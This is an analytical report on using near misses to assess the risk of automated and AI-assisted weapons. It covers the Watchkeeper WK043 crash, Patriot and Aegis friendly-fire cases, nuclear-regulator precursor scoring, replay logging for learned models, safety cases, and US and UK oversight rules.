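In the accident to Watchkeeper WK043, both the crew and the aircraft's computer failed at the points where they exchanged information. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose a way to find such weaknesses during a system's design. They demonstrate it on a hypothetical assistant for air traffic controllers, but the records of WK043 are detailed enough to try it on a real accident.

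1. **Draw the activity.** The analyst makes a diagram with a lane for each person or machine. Each follows a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. WK043 needs lanes for the test operator, the ground crew, the test computer and the aircraft.
2. **Mark the interactions.** These are the points where one lane's action feeds another's observation, such as the crew's take-off command.
3. **Apply general questions to each interaction.** One set asks whether people use the machine's output as its designers intended, or instead misuse, abuse or disuse it. The other set concerns the machine:
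   - accuracy: how often its output is acceptable;
   - bias: whether its errors follow a pattern;
   - variability: whether the same input always gives the same output;
   - stability: whether a small change of input can greatly change the output;
   - uncertainty: how it handles and reports confidence;
   - robustness: whether it copes near the edge of its intended conditions.
4. **Make the answers specific.** The analyst turns a general failure such as "unstable output" into one that could happen in this system.
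5. **Trace each failure.** The analyst follows it back to its causes and forward to its effects, looking for places where the design would dampen or amplify it.

For WK043, the second to fourth steps might produce these entries.

| Interaction | General failure | Specific failure |
|---|---|---|
| Test computer to operator and crew | Disuse of an accurate output | Staff dismissed both fault codes as normal |
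| Crew to aircraft | Incomplete delivery, which the method's ready-made questions do not cover | The take-off command reached Side A only |
| Aircraft to crew | Unstable output | Warnings repeatedly appeared and then cleared by themselves within 1 to 20 seconds |

The first failure can be traced back to the 2014 advice and the procedure nobody used. It led to a take-off with Side B in standby, and then to the crash when Side A failed. An engineer could break this sequence by making the test software forbid take-off when both codes appear.

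The method would have helped less with the monitor that ignored Side B's mode. That failure arose from the interaction between two parts of the machine, whereas Larwood and colleagues concentrate on interactions between people and machines. They say their method should supplement established safety engineering, and WK043 illustrates why. Choosing the right entries is also much easier after a crash than before one. A fair test would give the original design to analysts who had never heard of WK043 and count how many of these failures they listed.

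### What a learned model adds

WK043's computer followed rules that engineers had written. A learned model instead gets its behaviour from training, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs match the training examples. This makes near misses harder to analyse in three ways.

A learned model can fail on inputs unlike its training data. If the training images for a drone boat show only vessels moving under power, the model may miss one drifting side-on in fog. It may also report high confidence in a wrong answer, because the confidence figure comes from the same training. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) lists the absence of unusual scenarios from training data among the root causes of failure. Near misses are often unusual scenarios, so recordings of them are valuable training data. But engineers should reserve some recordings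 for testing, because a model that passes a case it was trained on may have learned only that case.

The reasons for a learned model's output are also hard to recover. GAO's staff could read the Patriot program and find the shortened number that caused the clock error. A learned model may contain millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "ignore small boats". Investigators can still change one part of the input and replay the event, for instance by removing the sun's reflection from an image, but the result will not show how the model treats other reflections.

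An update can remove one fault and introduce another, since retraining may change any of the model's parameters. Suppose the old version makes 40 errors in 1,000 recorded encounters and the new one makes 30. The new version may have corrected 22 of the old errors and introduced 12 in encounters the old version handled correctly. If those 12 all involve swimmers, the update has made the boat more dangerous even though it makes fewer errors overall. Engineers therefore need to test the new version on all the recordings, including those of ordinary encounters, before anyone decides whether to approve it.

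### What to record for a replay

WK043 shows how easily a log can be inadequate. Searchers never recovered its computer, so the inquiry had only the data that the aircraft had transmitted to the ground. The recorded throttle setting was useless because a known defect stopped it from updating. The ground station had calculated the recorded fuel flow from the suspect engine speed, so the fuel flow was not independent evidence about the engine.

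For a system with a learned model, the log should contain at least the following:

- the exact model version, including its trained numbers, settings and any random seed;
- the sensor input as the model received it, and the original input if other software had altered it first;
- every output with its confidence, including the possibilities the model ranked lower;
- whatever the model had stored from earlier inputs, if it has a memory;
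- any later filtering, and what the filter removed;
- the resulting command, who or what sent it, and what the vehicle did;
- the state of the radio link and what the operator's screen showed;
- times from synchronised clocks.

Investigators can easily overlook filtering that happens after a model detects something. For example, a model might detect a stalled boat with a confidence of 0.45, but a filter that discards everything below 0.5 to reduce false alarms would stop the detection from reaching the steering software. If the log contains only what reached the steering software, investigators may conclude that the model failed to detect the boat and spend months retraining it, when the problem was the filter.

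Storage is the main practical difficulty. One high-definition colour camera at 30 frames a second produces about 670 gigabytes an hour without compression. Compression saves a lot of space but slightly alters the images, and a model that is unstable in Larwood and colleagues' sense might not repeat its error on the altered version. A boat could keep the last few minutes of full data, save them permanently whenever a loose threshold is crossed, and also save random samples of uneventful operation. Analysts could search those samples for kinds of near miss that the thresholds weren't designed to detect.

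### Predicted and observed failures

In *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, a US Naval Postgraduate School study, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) examined what could go wrong if AI helped crews choose targets in air and missile defence. They reviewed earlier research, consulted experts and worked through imagined battles. They concluded that such systems would bring new and potentially dangerous failures whose causes may be hard to detect, predict and prevent.

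A student team at the school sorted the possible failures into four types, which Johnson summarises. Operational failures include a broken sensor or launcher. Programming failures include a model that labels a hostile missile as harmless. Failures of human–machine interaction include misreading the output or not trusting it. The last type is enemy attacks, such as hacking the network or tricking the model into a mistake.

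The researchers also group the remedies into four strategies:

- inherently safe design, such as using models that engineers can interpret;
- safety reserves, which here means extra effort on checking the data and training;
- safe failure, such as a system that recognises an unfamiliar situation, alerts the crew and returns control to them;
- procedural safeguards, such as audits and training.

Returning control to the crew is a doubtful remedy in missile defence, where they may have only seconds to act. Johnson and colleagues themselves expect that engagements may have to become more automated when time is very short. The system would therefore have to hand over control before the unfamiliar situation becomes urgent.

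These failures are predictions, useful for deciding what to test and record but not for estimating how often each will happen. The Watchkeeper crashes confirm that operators misread or dismiss a machine's messages, and WK043 also had a documented hardware failure. Neither the Watchkeeper inquiry nor the reports on the drone boats attribute an event to unusual scenarios missing from a model's training data or to an enemy manipulating a model. An analyst who uses the school's list to classify near misses should therefore record whether the evidence shows a failure or only the list suggests it.

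In one student's thesis from the school, a simulated ship used a laser against swarms of drones, shooting either the closest drone or the armed ones first. Three learning algorithms predicted whether the ship would win. Johnson reports results for 69 test battles per algorithm, and 29 of the 207 predictions were wrong. In 20 of those, the algorithm predicted a defeat and the ship won. In the other nine, it predicted a victory and the ship lost, which is more worrying because a crew that relied on the prediction might stay with a losing plan.

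The accuracy ranged from 77 to 97 per cent, depending on the algorithm and the ship's plan. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the ship won 100 of the 112 simulated battles in which it shot the armed drones first. A program that always predicted victory would have been right in 89 per cent of those battles. One of the three algorithms was right in only 79 per cent of its test battles with that plan.

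## Estimating accident risk from near misses

A service that has found 40 near misses in its recordings still has to estimate how many accidents the same faults are likely to cause. The best-known method is to apply a fixed ratio. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every industrial accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many safety staff have since taken this to mean that reducing minor events will reduce deaths in proportion.

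That holds only where minor and major events have the same causes. Most people who slip on an oily floor get up unhurt and a few break a hip, so fewer slips should mean fewer broken hips. But suppose an air-defence battery records 300 minor events in a year, of which 290 are slips, cuts and dropped tools, and ten are cases where the weapon labelled a friendly aircraft hostile. If better boots and gloves halve the first group, the total falls to 155. A fixed ratio would imply about half as many major accidents, but friendly pilots are in as much danger as before.

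A more useful estimate treats each type of near miss separately:

expected accidents per year = sum, over all types, of (near misses of that type per year × probability that the remaining barriers fail)

Applying Heinrich's ratio amounts to assuming that every type of near miss is equally likely to become an accident. The probability may be tiny for a wrong label that an operator has a minute to check, but it is large for a missile already flying towards a friendly drone, as in the Hessen's near miss.

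### How the nuclear regulator scores precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used this approach for decades. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The NRC uses the program to anticipate damage to a reactor's core.

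NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plants must report certain events, and a contractor discards about 85 per cent of the reports as unimportant. For the rest, an analyst may need to do a detailed calculation with a computer model of the plant's safety systems. The analyst marks whatever failed in the event as failed, leaves the other equipment with its usual chance of failing, and calculates how likely core damage would have been. The first calculation leaves out anything the crew could have done to recover, and later ones include it.

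If the event shut down the reactor, the result is the probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was broken but nothing happened, the result is the increase in that probability over the time it was broken. The Watchkeeper flights with a backup computer stuck in standby were the second kind. NRC generally calls an event a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The latest significant precursor was at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, where inspectors found a damaged reactor vessel head and other faults. NRC put the probability at six in a thousand.

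Analysts also look for failures that overlapped. If an emergency generator fails its monthly test, it may have been unusable since the previous test. If maintenance staff had the other generator out of service for five days of that month, the plant may have had neither generator available on those days, which an analyst could not tell from either record alone. On a warship, an analyst could similarly look for hours when faults in IFF and the Link 16 data network coincided.

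NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows that some precursors carry far more risk than others. Of the 74 that NRC identified between 2015 and 2024, two, both losses of outside electrical power, accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. A simple count would have given all 74 equal weight.

NRC also divides the sum of each year's probabilities by the number of reactor-years to get an average risk per reactor. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2016 Annual Report* (2017) warns against reading too much into this index. People once compared it with the core damage frequency that plant models predict, but many considered the comparison inappropriate. The index leaves out events that fell below the threshold and undiscovered faults. It also describes plants in general, and the National Academy of Engineering notes that the programme mainly aimed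 to evaluate all operating plants together. An armed service that calculated a similar index would learn more about a type of weapon than about one ship.

An air-defence version would need a model of how each barrier fails. This model is harder to build for an operator than for a pump, because staff can test a pump every month and record the result. A service would have to measure operators' failures in exercises, using false labels that the crew does not expect.

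### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An air-defence unit runs its weapon in automatic mode, so each veto that saves a friendly aircraft counts as a near miss. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every missile hits.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Friendly sorties within range in a year | 20,000 |
| Sorties that the weapon labels hostile | 40, or 1 in 500 |
| Operator vetoes | 40 |
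| Chance that a veto fails, from exercises | 1 in 200 |
| Expected friendly aircraft shot down in a year | 40 × 1/200 = 0.2 |

On these figures the unit should expect to shoot down one friendly aircraft every five years.

The estimate depends heavily on the chance that a veto fails. Suppose the unit estimated this chance by inserting 200 false labels into exercises, and operators missed one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true chance then runs from about 0.01 per cent to 2.8 per cent. With 40 near misses a year, the expected rate is between one shootdown in 200 years and slightly more than one a year. The unit could narrow this range much faster by running more exercises than by waiting for more near misses.

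### When one fault defeats two barriers

The example also assumes that a veto is equally likely to fail whatever caused the false label. Suppose that on 36 of the 40 sorties the aircraft flew an unusual path but had a working IFF set, so it answered the operator's query and the operator stopped the engagement. On the other four, the aircraft's IFF set had failed. The computer had labeled the aircraft hostile partly because it did not reply, and when the operator queried it again, the silence seemed to confirm the label. If an operator in that position fails to veto one time in four, the estimate changes as follows.

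| Cause of the false label | Near misses a year | Chance that a veto fails | Expected shootdowns a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual flight path | 36 | 1 in 200 | 0.18 |
| Failed IFF set | 4 | 1 in 4 | 1.00 |
| Total | 40 | | 1.18 |

The expected number of shootdowns is now almost six times as high, although the unit has had the same number of near misses. The exercises did not reveal this because every aircraft in them had a working IFF set.

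Engineers call a fault that disables several barriers a common cause. Multiplying the barriers' failure rates, the usual shortcut, can then greatly underestimate the risk. In the example, IFF sets failed on four of the year's 20,000 sorties, and the weapon gave 40 sorties a false label. An analyst who treated these as unrelated would expect them to coincide on 40 × 4/20,000 = 0.008 sorties a year, or once in 125 years. They coincided on four sorties that year because the IFF failures caused false labels. Nuclear plants have the same problem with backup equipment. The NRC's list of high-risk faults includes one at the Point Beach plant in 2001 that could have disabled all the auxiliary feedwater pumps.

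The common cause also changes which repair would prevent the most shootdowns. A software update that halved the false labels caused by flight paths would prevent 18 near misses a year but only 0.09 shootdowns. An IFF check after take-off that caught three of the four failed sets would prevent three near misses and 0.75 shootdowns. A commander who compared the repairs by the number of near misses prevented would choose the software update, even though it would prevent fewer shootdowns.

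If the fault is in the ship's own IFF equipment, as it was on the Gettysburg, it can hide the replies of every aircraft in the area at once. A ship might then have no near misses for a year and several in one night, so a quiet year is even weaker evidence of safety than it would be if near misses occurred independently.

### What zero accidents proves

If each trial has an independent chance *p* of ending in an accident, the chance of no accidents in *n* trials is

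(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which an accident-free run would still happen 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 20,000 sorties without a shootdown, the bound is 3/20,000, or about one in 6,700. Over the next 20,000 sorties, that rate would mean three shootdowns on average. A year without accidents is therefore compatible with a true average of up to three a year.

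The unit in the example could easily have had such a year. With failed IFF sets included, it has about a 26 per cent chance of vetoing all 40 false labels. If a veto failed only once in 200 times whatever the cause, the chance would be 82 per cent, so a clean record is consistent with both cases. The four sorties with failed sets provide even weaker evidence. The shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 53 per cent on the failure rate, so operators who succeeded four times out of four might still fail half the time.

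The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and that future trials will resemble past ones. If the same squadron returns by the same route every night, 100 landings may test the weapon little more than one would. The weapon may encounter very different tracks when another squadron arrives or when aircraft come back early and damaged.

After a software change, some earlier trials may no longer count. Suppose the unit used five software versions during the year, each for 4,000 sorties. If only the latest version's sorties count, the upper bound is 3/4,000, five times as high as before. That is usually too pessimistic, since many changes, such as an update to a map display, should not affect how the weapon classifies aircraft. But engineers need to explain why the earlier sorties still count, which is especially difficult after retraining a learned model.

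Moving a system to a new theatre can have the same effect, even if its software is unchanged. The Patriot clock error became dangerous after 20 hours of continuous operation in Saudi Arabia, so short runs in Europe could not have revealed it.

A war can end before there is enough evidence to show that a repair has worked. In 2003, Patriot caused two friendly-fire losses in 41,000 flights. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a repaired Patriot had a lower rate, the Army would need about 60,000 comparable flights without such a loss.

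### Two cases in 11 engagements

Hawley counts the two Patriot accidents of 2003 among 11 engagements, a rate of 18 per cent. He calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", although the system had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

A more serious problem is that this percentage depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had engaged 90 enemy missiles instead of nine and made the same two mistakes, the friendly-fire share would have been about 2 per cent, but the same number of friendly aircraft would have been lost. Pilots would learn more from the rate per flight, which has an interval of about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700.

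Even these wide intervals are valid only if conditions stayed the same, but the rules for firing changed after each accident. Hawley writes that Patriot launched no more missiles during the campaign after the second accident. The absence of a third is therefore not evidence that the system had improved at classifying aircraft.

The record is good enough to reject a very strong safety claim, such as a risk of one in a million per flight. At that risk, the chance of two or more losses in 41,000 flights would be only about 1 in 1,200. This calculation treats the two losses as independent. A shared fault would make a second loss less surprising, but the fault itself would contradict the claim.

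The Gettysburg's two launches at friendly jets in December 2024 led to one accident and one near miss. Two launches are too few to estimate how often such a missile hits, since the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 99 per cent. The launches were also not independent, because the same watch team fired both missiles within about a minute, using the same faulty equipment. An analyst estimating how often cruisers misidentify friendly jets should therefore count one episode with two targets. Counting two episodes would exaggerate the rate, and leaving out the second jet because it survived would hide the extent of the fault.

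The near miss should still count heavily in the calculation, because few barriers remained once the missile was in flight. If the missile had a one in two chance of hitting, that near miss contributed as much expected harm as 100 of the example unit's routine vetoes, each of which had a one in 200 chance of failing.

### Near misses that people read as successes

People who have just seen a system come through a near miss safely may not believe an estimate that it is dangerous. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. They say managers judge a near miss to be a success and so feel safer. They distinguish this felt risk from the calculated, statistical risk. On that view, an officer could know the correct odds of an accident and still feel that they did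 not apply to his own crew.

Dillon and Tinsley tested the idea with scenarios about space missions. In their second experiment, all participants received data on failures, but only one group read a final paragraph about near misses, so a difference between the groups' choices could be attributed to that paragraph. Participants who read about near misses took more risk. In another task, the researchers offered students payoffs for managing a vehicle's daily operations using estimates of wheel damage.

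*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) extended the argument to people deciding whether to protect themselves from a storm. Outside the laboratory, Kunreuther and colleagues had already reported in 1978 that people who had escaped flood damage by luck were more likely to let their flood insurance lapse.

Near misses can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) distinguished disasters that almost happened from disasters that could have happened but did not. The first kind can make a system seem vulnerable and lead people to take less risk, while the second can make it seem resilient and lead them to take more. The same veto may fit both descriptions. "The operator caught the error" makes the unit seem safe, whereas "the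 operator had four seconds left and no working IFF" makes it seem lucky. The wording of the report can therefore influence what the unit learns, so the report should include the time remaining and the barriers that had already failed.

A later experiment did not find the same increase in risk-taking. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) had 160 people trade insurance against losses on a roulette wheel. (This Heinrich is an economist, not the author of the 1931 ratio.) The wheel had 18 fields, one of which cost an uninsured player 18 units of experimental money. The two fields beside it counted as near losses. Each participant played 18 rounds for real money and experienced, on average, two near losses and one loss.

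In one part of the experiment, 96 participants stated how much they valued the insurance, and a random draw set the price. Near losses had no significant effect on their valuations. The other 64 participants traded in a market. After a near loss, buyers raised their bids by 0.26 units, compared with an average bid of about 2.2 across the whole experiment. They were therefore taking slightly less risk, the opposite of what Dillon and Tinsley had found. Heinrich and colleagues suggest that traders were reacting to what they expected others to do, although seeing other people's bids may also have influenced them.

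The two results conflict less than they appear to. The roulette players could see that the odds were one in 18, so a near loss gave them no new information. An air-defence crew does not know how often its weapon mislabels aircraft, and a near miss is some of the best evidence the crew will get. Heinrich and colleagues also point out that their near losses mostly came just before the losing field. In a similar experiment by Wu and colleagues, players became more cautious when the wheel stopped just before a loss and less cautious when it stopped just after. None of these studies tested weapon crews. Hawley's account of the Army's complacency about Patriot after the close calls of 1991 fits Dillon and Tinsley's theory, although it is only one person's explanation of one case.

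A successful veto should reassure a crew a little. Suppose an analyst thinks that operators facing a failed IFF set miss either one false label in four or one in 40, and considers the two rates equally likely. After one successful veto, the probability of the higher miss rate falls from 50 per cent to about 43 per cent. That small improvement should not outweigh the discovery that the weapon had labelled a friendly aircraft hostile.

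### More danger or more candour

All these calculations require the number of near misses, but a service usually has only the number of reports. If a unit files ten reports one year and 20 the next, the near misses may have doubled, or its people may have become twice as likely to report them. The count can also rise by chance. A unit that averages ten independent reports a year will file 16 or more in about one year in 20, even if neither the danger nor its people's willingness to report changes.

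The number of reports can be a poor guide to the number of serious events. In 2016, US plants filed 352 reports, in which NRC found 11 precursors. In 2024 they filed only 165, but NRC still identified ten precursors, including one from an inspection for which the plant had filed no event report. These plants are legally required to report, so a voluntary military programme could easily miss a larger share of precursors.

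The best check is a second count that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as a search of recorded engagements. If the search also misses some events, the analyst can estimate the total from the overlap between the two sources:

estimated near misses = (operator reports × events found in recordings) ÷ events in both

Biologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations from marked and recaptured animals. An example with invented numbers shows how the formula distinguishes between the two explanations for a doubling of reports.

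| | First year | Second year, more candour | Second year, more danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator reports | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Events found in recordings | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Events in both | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Estimated near misses | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Share that operators reported | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The formula assumes that whether an event appears in one source does not affect its chance of appearing in the other. If dramatic events are more likely to be reported and also more likely to be noticed in the recordings, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The trend may still be usable if this bias stays about the same from year to year.

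The analyst should also divide the number of near misses by the number of friendly sorties, since a unit that handles twice as much traffic will probably have more near misses even if the weapon has not changed. Crews can rarely conceal a missile launch, so if reports of vetoes double while launches at friendly aircraft stay level, the increase is more likely to come from franker reporting than from more near misses. Launches are so rare, however, that this comparison may need data from the whole fleet. If reports jump in the month when a service promises confidentiality or issues a new list of reportable events, the jump probably reflects the new rule, especially if units that had not yet adopted it saw no increase.

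A flat trend needs the same caution. NRC found no statistically significant trend in precursors involving failed emergency generators between 2015 and 2024, yet the 16 such precursors in the last three years equalled the highest three-year total in the programme's history. NRC takes the lack of rising trends as a sign that its oversight works. But with only about seven precursors of all kinds a year, a real increase in one kind could continue for several years before a statistical test detected it.

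## Using the findings in safety assurance

A service can use counts and rates to judge how concerned to be about a type of near miss. Its decision about what to do with the weapon depends on why people thought the weapon was safe. Engineers record those reasons in a safety case, so an analyst can check them against what happened in the near miss.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A safety case begins with a claim about a stated use, such as "this ship's air defence weapon is acceptably safe in automatic mode near friendly aircraft". This claim is too broad to test directly, so engineers divide it into narrower claims and argue that these are enough to establish it. They keep dividing until they reach claims that they can support with evidence, such as trial results or a calculation. The argument also depends on assumptions, which are statements that it needs but nobody has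 proved. Many engineers draw the whole argument as a diagram. One common format, Goal Structuring Notation, has a separate symbol for assumptions, which makes them harder to overlook.

One narrower claim would be "the operator will stop a mistaken engagement". Suppose that in automatic mode the weapon launches 20 seconds after it labels a track hostile, unless someone halts it. The support for the claim might look like this, with invented figures.

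| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The operator notices the engagement | Operators heard the alarm in all 60 trials | Someone is always at the console |
| The operator has grounds to doubt a wrong label | The ship can call friendly aircraft by radio | The radio still works when IFF does not |
| The operator objects in time | An average of 6 seconds in a simulator | No trained operator needs more than 10 seconds |
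| The halt command works | 500 tests, each completed within 2 seconds | The software has not changed since the tests |

The argument is that 10 seconds to object and 2 seconds to halt add up to 12, which leaves 8 to spare.

In the earlier example of the friendly helicopter, the corrected recordings showed that the operator objected 15 seconds after the combat system labelled it a missile. In automatic mode, her halt would have taken effect after 17 seconds, three seconds before launch. The helicopter would have survived, so the claim would have held. But the argument for the claim was wrong, because it assumed that a trained operator needs no more than 10 seconds to object. Nothing in the safety case now rules out an operator taking 19 seconds, in which case the halt would take effect one second after launch.

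How much one event matters depends on how the engineers worded the assumption. A single counterexample disproves "No trained operator needs more than 10 seconds", but would only weaken "99 operators in 100 need no more than 10 seconds". The second wording is more realistic, but it is also easier to keep defending as contrary evidence accumulates, so the engineers should state in advance how many slow responses would make them abandon it.

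Researchers who study safety cases call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". Some defeaters, such as a shootdown, show that the claim is false. The helicopter's near miss shows only that the argument for the claim fails, and that is much easier to ignore when no one was hurt.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a crewed surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A precursor occurred in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which landed safely. People who begin a safety case already convinced of its conclusion will tend to count such a landing in its favour. A separate team whose only job is to look for defeaters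 would be a partial remedy.

### From a failed assumption to full use

After the helicopter's near miss, staff should first update the hazard log, which records each known hazard, its risk and the measures that control it. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system-safety standard, staff rate every hazard for severity and probability. A launch at a crewed helicopter is "catastrophic" because it could kill people. If the program office had rated its probability "improbable", the hazard would be a medium risk. Raising the probability one step, to "remote", would make it a serious risk, which a more senior official has to accept. The entry should also name the assumption that failed, so that staff can look for other safety cases that depend on it.

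Somebody then has to decide whether to restrict the weapon until engineers have repaired it. The obvious restriction is to ban automatic mode near friendly aircraft, but waiting for an operator's approval leaves less time to stop an incoming missile. A missile skimming the sea at 900 metres per second might appear on the ship's radar at about 27 kilometres. If an operator took 17 seconds to approve a launch, the missile would cover 15 of those kilometres. A commander who expects such attacks might reasonably prefer a narrower restriction, such as keeping helicopters out of one sector. Either restriction is a new barrier with its own assumptions. When Patriot units put their launchers on standby in 2003, they did not foresee that making a launcher ready would also release it to fire.

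MIL-STD-882E ranks the options for a lasting repair. Engineers should first try to eliminate the hazard or reduce it through design, then add safety features, then warnings, and rely on procedures and training last. On this ship, the software could hold fire on any new track that appears where a friendly aircraft's track has just vanished. A warning could sound when a friendly track disappears. Training might bring operators' response times back below 10 seconds. It makes sense to put training last because people forget it and crews change, although it may be all that a ship at sea can arrange in the short term.

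Engineers can test new software by replaying the helicopter event, and then replaying ordinary recordings to check that the weapon still engages real missiles. They also have to test the operators, using exercises in which the crew does not expect a false label. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting the claim that 99 operators in 100 respond in time would take about 300 trials without a failure. A service that can run only 30 trials should make a weaker claim and add another barrier.

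The official who decides whether to restore full use should set the pass mark before seeing the results, and preferably should not be responsible for the program's schedule. Mixed results might justify restoring automatic mode only on ships with the new software. The revised safety case should state what would reopen it, such as any recorded objection that came more than 12 seconds after the label. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, similarly requires developers to choose measurements tied to the claims in their safety case and keep taking them once the product is in use, so a bad reading counts against a claim even if nobody was hurt.

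### What the rules require after fielding

The military rules are less explicit. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) covers hazards from design through use to disposal. When a contract cites the standard without naming specific tasks, only Sections 3 and 4 are mandatory, according to EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E*. Section 4 still requires the program office to keep its hazard records current after fielding, as users, software and missions change and as accident data arrive. If the office finds a new hazard or decides that a known one is riskier than it thought, an official must formally accept the risk again.

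A near miss can therefore reopen an acceptance of risk under MIL-STD-882E, but only if the program office hears about the event and concludes that the risk has risen. An office that treats the helicopter's escape as proof that the operator works as a barrier would not reach that conclusion.

The standard has changed little. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the September 2023 amendment as the current version. According to slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard by 2024 and scheduled six meetings to review them. If the reviewers agreed, the Air Force would publish a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in stages. No successor appears to have come out by November 2026.

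The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. This exemption probably covers the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot. The directive also requires new tests when a fielded system changes, including through machine learning. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those of the original.

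A near miss does not meet these conditions by itself, because it is new information about a weapon that may not have changed. It could lead to new tests if engineers changed the software in response. A change in how a weapon is used is easier to miss. Just Security describes drones that can carry out a whole mission alone but whose operators still make the final decision to attack. If a commander dropped that last step, the claim that an operator will stop a mistake would lose its support, even though the software had not changed.

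The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive by the end of September, but no new text appears to be public. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system's outcomes and correct it. Recording near misses would be an obvious way to do this, but the memorandum's definition of incident response covers degraded performance and lost data. If a weapon has mislabelled helicopters at the same rate since it entered service, its performance has not degraded, so its near misses might not count as incidents.

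Britain's equivalent for AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which the Ministry of Defence calls the "principal policy framework" for adopting AI safely and responsibly. *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024), a summary in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, lists safety, assurance and requirements for the whole life of a system among the policy's subjects. The law firm Burges Salmon says that, under the accompanying guidance for suppliers, assurance is a cycle with continuous review of the risks, and suppliers should provide documents about the whole system as well as the model.

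A near miss would be a good reason to start that review early. Neither the summary nor the law firm's account mentions a rule requiring an approval to be reopened after a near miss, so the decision appears to rest with whoever is responsible for the risk. Version 1.1, from November 2024, still seems to be current. The main change in 2025 was that each major part of the ministry gained a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

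The US Congress may go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require weapons to record how they selected targets and to give operators a way to intervene. The House version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Negotiators were still working on the final text when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. A repository would make near misses much easier to find, but an official would still have to be made responsible for acting on them.

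### Independent testing and the push for speed

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the main check on whether a repaired weapon works in realistic conditions. Its staff do not answer to the program offices whose weapons they assess, and they reported the tracking problems on the cruiser Chosin in 2025. That May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46, arguing that much of its work was redundant. The 2026 budget request proposed cutting its funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The Senate's draft bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt.

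The Senate committee wants a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with authority to conduct operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would know the weapons well and could test them often. But it would also have reasons to want them in service, so its results would be a poor substitute for an outside office's.

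Read literally, Hegseth's rules for counter-drone weapons could prevent a new safety review after a near miss. Under a memorandum he signed on 28 September 2026, a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk", as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* puts it. The rule makes sense as a way to stop the Army from redoing the Navy's work while drones attack its bases, but a near miss can reveal a risk in a weapon that hasn't changed. The Pentagon could remove the ambiguity by adding "or new evidence of risk". *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth later issued a corrected version, so the exact wording may have changed.

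The memorandum also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and allows interim approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. An interim approval that expires unless the unit submits its records could suit near-miss analysis well.

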